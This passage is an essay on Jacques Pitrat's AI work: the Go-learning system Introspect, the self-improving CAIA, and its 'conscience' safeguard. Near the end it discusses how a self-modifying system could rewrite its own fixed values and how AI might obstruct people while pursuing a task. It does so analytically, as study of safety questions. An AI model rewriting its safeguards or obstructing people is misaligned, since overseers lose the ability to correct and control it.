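Pitrat also wanted more monitoring, as well as meta-monitoring, which would track a series of experiments the way monitoring tracks work on a single problem. It might show, for example, that the system keeps repeating similar experiments or has neglected a family of problems. As the system became more independent, it would also need a "conscience" to prevent dangerous changes.

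Pitrat's paper has no scores for MALICE like those available after every change to Rolling Stone, so we can't tell how much the experiments improved its problem solving. P34 shows that an experiment could lead to solving one difficult problem, but Pitrat still had to turn the discovery into better knowledge for choosing variables.

### Introspect, a program that learned Go by observing itself

Pitrat's student Cazenave had already built a system, Introspect, that could complete this last step in a narrower field. His thesis, *Système d'Apprentissage par Auto-Observation* (1996), applied it mainly to the game of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board, and adjacent stones of the same colour form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties, and a chain without liberties is captured. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 36 in chess, so programs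 of the time could not examine them all and relied on expert knowledge.

Experts had the usual difficulty stating this knowledge. In a paper on Introspect as a model of consciousness, Cazenave writes that strong players who program Go first give the machine what they think they know, and are then horrified by how it plays. They improve the program by comparing its reasoning with their own and working out what is missing. Introspect automates this comparison. It starts with the rules of Go, simple definitions of goals such as capturing or connecting chains, and a set of problems.

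In one example, Introspect concludes that two white chains are separate because it has found no move that threatens to connect them. White then makes a move, and Introspect finds that another white move would connect the chains. Because it missed this threat, it analyses the position again and records a trace of its deductions. It follows them back to facts about the board before White's move, and these facts become the conditions of a new rule.

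At first the rule fits only this position, so Introspect must generalise it. In another of Cazenave's examples, the explanation includes the condition that a chain's number of liberties, 3, is greater than 1. Introspect replaces the 3 with a variable because it came from the position, but keeps the 1 because it was already in the rule that Introspect used. The new condition is that the chain has more than one liberty. Because Introspect generalises only what its reasoning allows, Cazenave regards the results as theorems of Go.

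Cazenave tested this on 20 problems from a book for beginners. Introspect learned from the first five, for which he supplied the solution moves, and then tried the other 15. It solved 12 (80%) and gave no answer to the other three. This is direct evidence that what the system learned from its own reasoning applied to new problems, though the test was small and drew on only one elementary book.

The method also works for goals that a player can partly achieve. In *Learning with Fuzzy Definitions of Goals*, Cazenave measures how safe a group of stones is by the number of empty points it can reach. The safety is 0 for three points or fewer, (n − 3)/9 for n points between 3 and 12, and 1 for 12 or more. If a move takes a group from 3 points to 10, its safety rises from 0 to 0.78. If Introspect had predicted a smaller rise, it has to explain the difference.

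Every rule that Introspect learns takes additional time to check. It reorders the conditions of its rules to check them faster, and translates the rules into C++. In 1996 it had no way of forgetting useless rules, so Cazenave limited learning to problems he had selected. He later added a filter that rejects, for example, rules that leave a player with more than five possible replies, since these rarely help.

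The result was Gogol, a Go program with a million lines of C++. Cazenave (1998), in *Metaprogramming Forced Moves*, reports that the learned rules let it safely consider one to five of about 250 moves when pursuing a tactical goal. In August 1997 Gogol played in the FOST Cup, an international tournament in Nagoya. Cazenave (1997), in *IJCAI'97 : La troisième coupe FOST*, reports that it came sixth of 40 and was the best non-commercial program, but Cazenave's (2020) slides for Pitrat's memorial day put it fifth.

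Gogol finished ahead of commercial programs that had taken more than ten person-years of work, a strong result for a doctoral project. But Introspect wrote only the tactical part of Gogol, so the ranking also depends on the rest of the program.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from self-observation. The 1998 paper describes another way to produce the rules, in which meta-rules derive them directly from the rules of Go without studying examples. Cazenave's *Réflexivité et programmation du jeu de Go* presents this method as a possible replacement for learning by self-observation. Both methods rely on metaknowledge, so Gogol is good evidence for Pitrat's broader claim, but weaker evidence that a system has to watch itself at work to improve.

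## How this work led to CAIA, and how far CAIA got

MALICE's experiments took over one part of a researcher's job, and Pitrat wanted his next system to do the whole job. He called it CAIA, for *Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle* (artificial researcher in artificial intelligence). It grew out of MACISTE and used MALICE as its problem solver.

He gives his reasons in *Artificial Beings*, his 2009 book about the system. AI was developing slowly, and although he was certain that machines could become more intelligent than people, he had come to doubt that human intelligence could build them without help. Evolution fitted our brains for hunting, gathering and raising children, so there is no reason to expect them to be ideal for proving theorems. Working memory, for instance, holds only about seven items. Pitrat illustrates this with a sentence in which a mouse, a cat, a dog, a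 woman and a soldier all appear before the first verb. Nobody can follow it, but the same facts are easy to understand one at a time.

The only available help was AI itself. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, recalls Pitrat's view that AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they do too much of the work their systems should do.

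One could object that these are the limits of a single brain, and that people already get around them with notes, teams and ordinary software. Pitrat's main precedent for bootstrapping was the computer. Engineers designed the first ones by hand in the 1940s and 1950s, but nobody could design a modern one without computers. This shows bootstrapping can work, although chip-design software, unlike a researcher, does not have to decide what is worth designing.

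CAIA continued the bootstrap that Pitrat had begun with MACISTE, about 1,500 versions earlier. If every version is better than the last, either the improvements get larger or the human has less to do. Pitrat thought the key step was to build an artificial AI scientist, because it could improve itself and also develop methods for mathematics, physics or management.

### A month without Pitrat

*A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) describes five agents in CAIA. The three most important are MALICE, which looks for elegant solutions to constraint satisfaction problems, MONITOR, which watches MALICE at work, and MANAGER, which does much of what a researcher does with a solver. MANAGER chooses its own tasks, generates the knowledge that MALICE uses, invents problems, runs experiments and searches the results for anomalies. If MALICE fails to find an elegant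 solution, MANAGER looks for the reason. It also writes brute-force programs for particular problems. This was an advance on 2001, when Pitrat was still writing MALICE's action sequences himself.

Pitrat ran CAIA in what he called "lives". Each lasted more than three million seconds, or about five weeks, on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. During a life he did not intervene or even watch. Bugs occurred, but none stopped the system. He usually ended a life after about a month because by then he had more than enough improvements to make.

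*Artificial Beings* sets out who did what in 2009:

| Activity | CAIA | Pitrat |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Solved them, created new ones and judged which were worth keeping | Limited the types of problem and used a formal language for them |
| Methods | Created several and looked for the reasons when one did badly | Gave the system new abilities |
| Experiments | Ran and analysed them | Interpreted the analyses |
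| Bugs | Found the faulty instructions and broke out of endless loops | Corrected the instructions |
| New versions | Helped to produce them | Decided when to make one and what to change |

Pitrat called CAIA autonomous, but he did not think that running alone was enough to make a system autonomous. A traffic light can run alone for years, but its next colour is always predictable. CAIA was also deterministic, but its decisions depended on so many earlier operations that nobody could predict them in practice. Pitrat warned readers not to take his vocabulary too literally. When he wrote that an artificial being "thinks", he meant that it processes data to produce new data, which help determine what it does next.

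Five weeks of unattended work is good evidence that CAIA was robust, but weaker evidence that it was a scientist, because progress still depended on Pitrat to interpret the analyses and decide what to change. MALICE had the same limitation in 2001.

### How much of CAIA did CAIA write?

How far CAIA got depends on the measure. Sabah reports that CAIA had 450,000 lines of C and that Pitrat had not written a single one. But he had written almost none of MACISTE either, and someone still had to write the rules behind the code.

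In an article for *Bulletin No 100* (2018) of AfIA, the French AI association, Pitrat wrote that CAIA had 14,000 rules and had itself created a large part of them. A former student who attended one of his seminars wrote that CAIA had programmed only about 15% of its own modules (*Seminar with Jacques Pitrat the father of symbolic AI*, an undated post on the blog of the software company Yseop). The two accounts are compatible, since a few modules could contain many rules, but the 15% figure is a better guide to how much of the design Pitrat had handed over to CAIA.

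He wanted this share to reach 100%, so that no knowledge of human origin remained. In the 2018 article he describes three ways to do this. The first is to make the problems more general, for example by allowing variables with infinitely many possible values. The second is to remove the instructions for use that people slip into supposedly declarative knowledge. The third is to replace a module with a "super-module" that creates it, and then perhaps to replace the super-module with something that creates super-modules. Pitrat admitted that he knew from hard experience how difficult it is to write rules that create rules that create rules.

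This kind of progress is hard for outsiders to see. An ordinary AI program gets better results as its author improves it, but a bootstrapped system may improve by getting the same results with less human knowledge. Reviewers therefore can't judge it by its scores, and 14,000 rules are too many to read. Pitrat also saw no point in polishing a module meant only to produce its replacement, so much of what a reviewer saw would be imperfect. He concluded that nobody could really judge a bootstrap until it was finished.

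That conclusion goes too far, because it is possible to measure both the share of modules that the system wrote and the difference in performance when one of them replaces a human-written module. Pitrat says that CAIA's modules often did better than his originals, and he could have shown this in a table. The Yseop post also says that CAIA solved 230 families of problems, usually better than specialised algorithms, but does not name the algorithms.

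### The Saint-Exupéry problem

CAIA's solutions to individual problems are easier to check. Besides trying different values for the unknowns, it tries different methods, which can save a lot of work. Sabah gives the example of finding positive whole numbers m and n, both below 10¹⁸, such that 4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034. A program that tries values has hundreds of millions of candidates for n, even after it excludes those that make 3n² too large. CAIA deduces that n is even, because 4m and the total are both even and so 3n² must be too. Then n² is a multiple of 4, and so is the whole left side, but the right side is not, so there is no solution. The same argument covers all whole numbers, including negative ones, which a program could not check by trying values because there are infinitely many.

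A harder example comes from the English-language blog that Pitrat kept from 2013 to 2019, according to the memorial issue's *Introduction*. Quinqueton retells it in detail. The puzzle, attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, concerns a box made of one-centimetre cubes, whose height equals the diagonal of its base. The area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. How high is the box? If A and B are the sides of the base, C is the height and P is the prime, the conditions are:

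AB = 311,850P and A² + B² = C²

CAIA begins by looking for symmetries, which MALICE could not do in 2001. The requirement that an exchange of unknowns leave the conditions unchanged is itself a set of constraints, so CAIA can treat the search for symmetries as one more problem and solve it with its usual methods. Here it finds one symmetry, the exchange of A and B, and adds the constraint B ≤ A. The rest of the solution goes as follows:

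1. A and B cannot both be odd, because the sum of two odd squares is even but not a multiple of 4, and so cannot be a square. Either both are even or exactly one is.
2. If both are even, AB is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2.
3. If only one is even, C is odd. Every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the square of the even side, which is the difference between two odd squares, is a multiple of 8. The even side must then be a multiple of 4, and again P = 2.
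4. AB is therefore 623,700. CAIA tries every pair of factors: 30 pairs in which both are even, 36 in which only the larger is even and 24 in which only the smaller is.
5. Of these 90 pairs, two make A² + B² a perfect square. They are 825 and 756, which give a height of 1,119, and 1,155 and 540, which give 1,275.

CAIA numbers its constraints as it creates them. The symmetry constraint is number 4, and the next one in the explanation is number 22. CAIA left out the ones in between because the solution did not depend on them.

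The mathematicians avoid separate cases by introducing three new numbers, D, M and N. They write the sides as D(N² − M²) and 2DMN, and the height as D(M² + N²), where M and N have no common factor and one of them is even. They also find that P = 2. It follows that D² divides 311,850, so D divides 45. The two solutions have D = 3 and D = 15.

Pitrat thought CAIA's version was clearer, though longer. Every step follows obviously from the conditions, and the reader never has to wonder where M, N and D came from. But few people would want to check 90 pairs by hand, and the shorter proof shows why there are so few possibilities. Quinqueton observes that people readily invent objects just for a proof, but CAIA did not do so here.

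CAIA also received the problem as equations, not as a story about a box. Pitrat thought translating the story into equations was difficult too, and joked that formulating problems was too intelligent a job to leave to humans. Many other parts of research can't be expressed as constraints as neatly as symmetry can. For example, CAIA could find a good method for choosing which intermediate results to keep, but it could never be sure that the method was the best.

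### Consciousness and conscience

Pitrat built CAIA without aiming to make a conscious machine, and noticed only after it had begun to work well that some of its mechanisms resembled two human capacities. He called its ability to observe itself "consciousness" and its ability to judge its own actions and results "conscience".

CAIA's consciousness depends on two ordinary engineering features. Its knowledge is as declarative as possible, so the system can examine it. It also keeps a stack of function calls, which records which functions are running and what called each one. CAIA can therefore stop at any step, record what it is doing and carry on as if nothing had happened. People cannot do this, and can lose their train of thought when they stop to write down an idea. Observing everything all the time would be slow and mostly pointless, so an AI system can run at normal speed and examine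 what it is doing only when something it has decided to observe comes up.

Pitrat especially valued the "meta-explanations" that this made possible. An explanation justifies each step of a solution, while a meta-explanation gives the reason for trying that step. He had felt the lack of them when he was taught mathematics. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, a teacher may consider n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. No number from 2 to n divides n! + 1, so it has a prime factor larger than n. This justifies each step, but it does not tell the student how anyone thought of n! + 1.

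Prade and Haton caution against reading too much into the word "consciousness", which here refers only to the system's capacity to examine how it works and learn from its failures. They consider CAIA closer to a super-ALICE (ALICE is Laurière's solver) than to a human brain. The Saint-Exupéry solution supports their view because, though impressive, it is still constraint solving with extra levels that choose and examine the methods.

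Conscience had the more practical everyday purpose of letting CAIA decide whether a result was good, whether a new problem was interesting and which task to do next. It was also the safeguard that Pitrat had called for in 2001. Sabah describes this safeguard as a robust module that would watch over the whole system. It would have some values that never change and some general principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations, such as permanently deleting components that took a lot of work to create and have long proved effective.

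The danger in this example is to the system's own abilities, much as a bad edit to a compiler can ruin the next version. Pitrat's other precaution, making a backup before any change, also guards against this. Because a damaged system can restart from a copy, he thought it could try experiments that would be too risky for a person.

Sabah adds that the values should remain fixed and that the system should be unable to change them. This is hard to reconcile with Pitrat's plan for a system that could change any of its modules, including the ones that replace modules, and that would eventually contain no knowledge of human origin. A conscience that people wrote and the system can't change would be an exception to both aims. But if the system can rewrite its conscience, the safeguard depends on the judgement of the version doing the rewriting. Pitrat was aware of at least part of the problem,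 since one chapter of *Artificial Beings* discusses how difficult it is for a being to modify its own conscience.

### Pitrat on superhuman AI

Porcheron connects Pitrat's hopes with a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it kept obeying them. Pitrat believed that metaknowledge could bring AI to this point, often called the singularity.

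He was much less worried than Good about docility. In his AfIA article, he advised people not to fixate on AI systems seizing power, since this fear assumes that their intelligence will resemble ours. He argued that evolution favoured domineering and aggressive creatures, and he saw no reason for us to give AI systems this behaviour. But he thought we would have to get used to living with beings more intelligent than ourselves.

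This argument covers machines that seek power because their builders made them want it, but not machines that obstruct people, without any aggression, because doing so helps them complete some other task. Pitrat's conscience module rests on the assumption that a system without bad intentions can still do harm, but he does not apply this to harm outside the system.

Pitrat called his article a 100-year perspective, and he was not certain that the bootstrap would ever succeed, because it requires so much human intelligence along the way. He feared that the success of narrower systems would draw researchers away from strong AI, his term for AI with general intelligence, and wrote that it would be irresponsible to refuse the effort just because the task was too complex.

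### After CAIA

At the memorial day in March 2020, *From CAIA to RefPerSys* (Starynkevitch, 2020) presented the RefPerSys project as "a future successor to CAIA". Starynkevitch and Chakravarti called it a potential successor in their 2021 draft. Both phrases express an intention to continue Pitrat's research on reflective systems, and don't mean that RefPerSys had taken over CAIA's abilities.

Meanwhile most of the field had moved to deep learning, in which neural networks learn from data without anyone writing down the rules. Quinqueton acknowledges its achievements but objects, as researchers did in the 1980s, that it is hard to extract what a network has learned in a form people can read. He suspects that deep learning dominates only temporarily, because of the demand for quick results. So far it has remained dominant. Porcheron, who is more conciliatory, points out that AlphaZero, the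 successor to AlphaGo Zero, became the best player of chess and shogi by the same method. He suggests research on a bootstrap that combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge like Pitrat's. According to the Yseop post, Pitrat himself thought people should also keep working on deep learning for its quick gains, since the singularity was so far away.

The closest recent counterpart to CAIA is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* as a pipeline for the whole research process. It generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and analyses the data. In 2025, one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference (Vector Institute, *The AI Scientist*, 2026). Pitrat was right that AI could do AI research, and that running and analysing experiments was a good job to hand over. The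 AI Scientist also interprets results and writes papers, which CAIA left to people in 2009, and it arrived much sooner than a 100-year perspective would suggest. But it relies on large language models, whose knowledge consists of billions of learned numbers rather than declarative rules written by people. Neither people nor the models can read or edit that knowledge the way CAIA could examine its rules. Pitrat was wrong to expect that a system would have to be able to inspect its own knowledge before it could do research.
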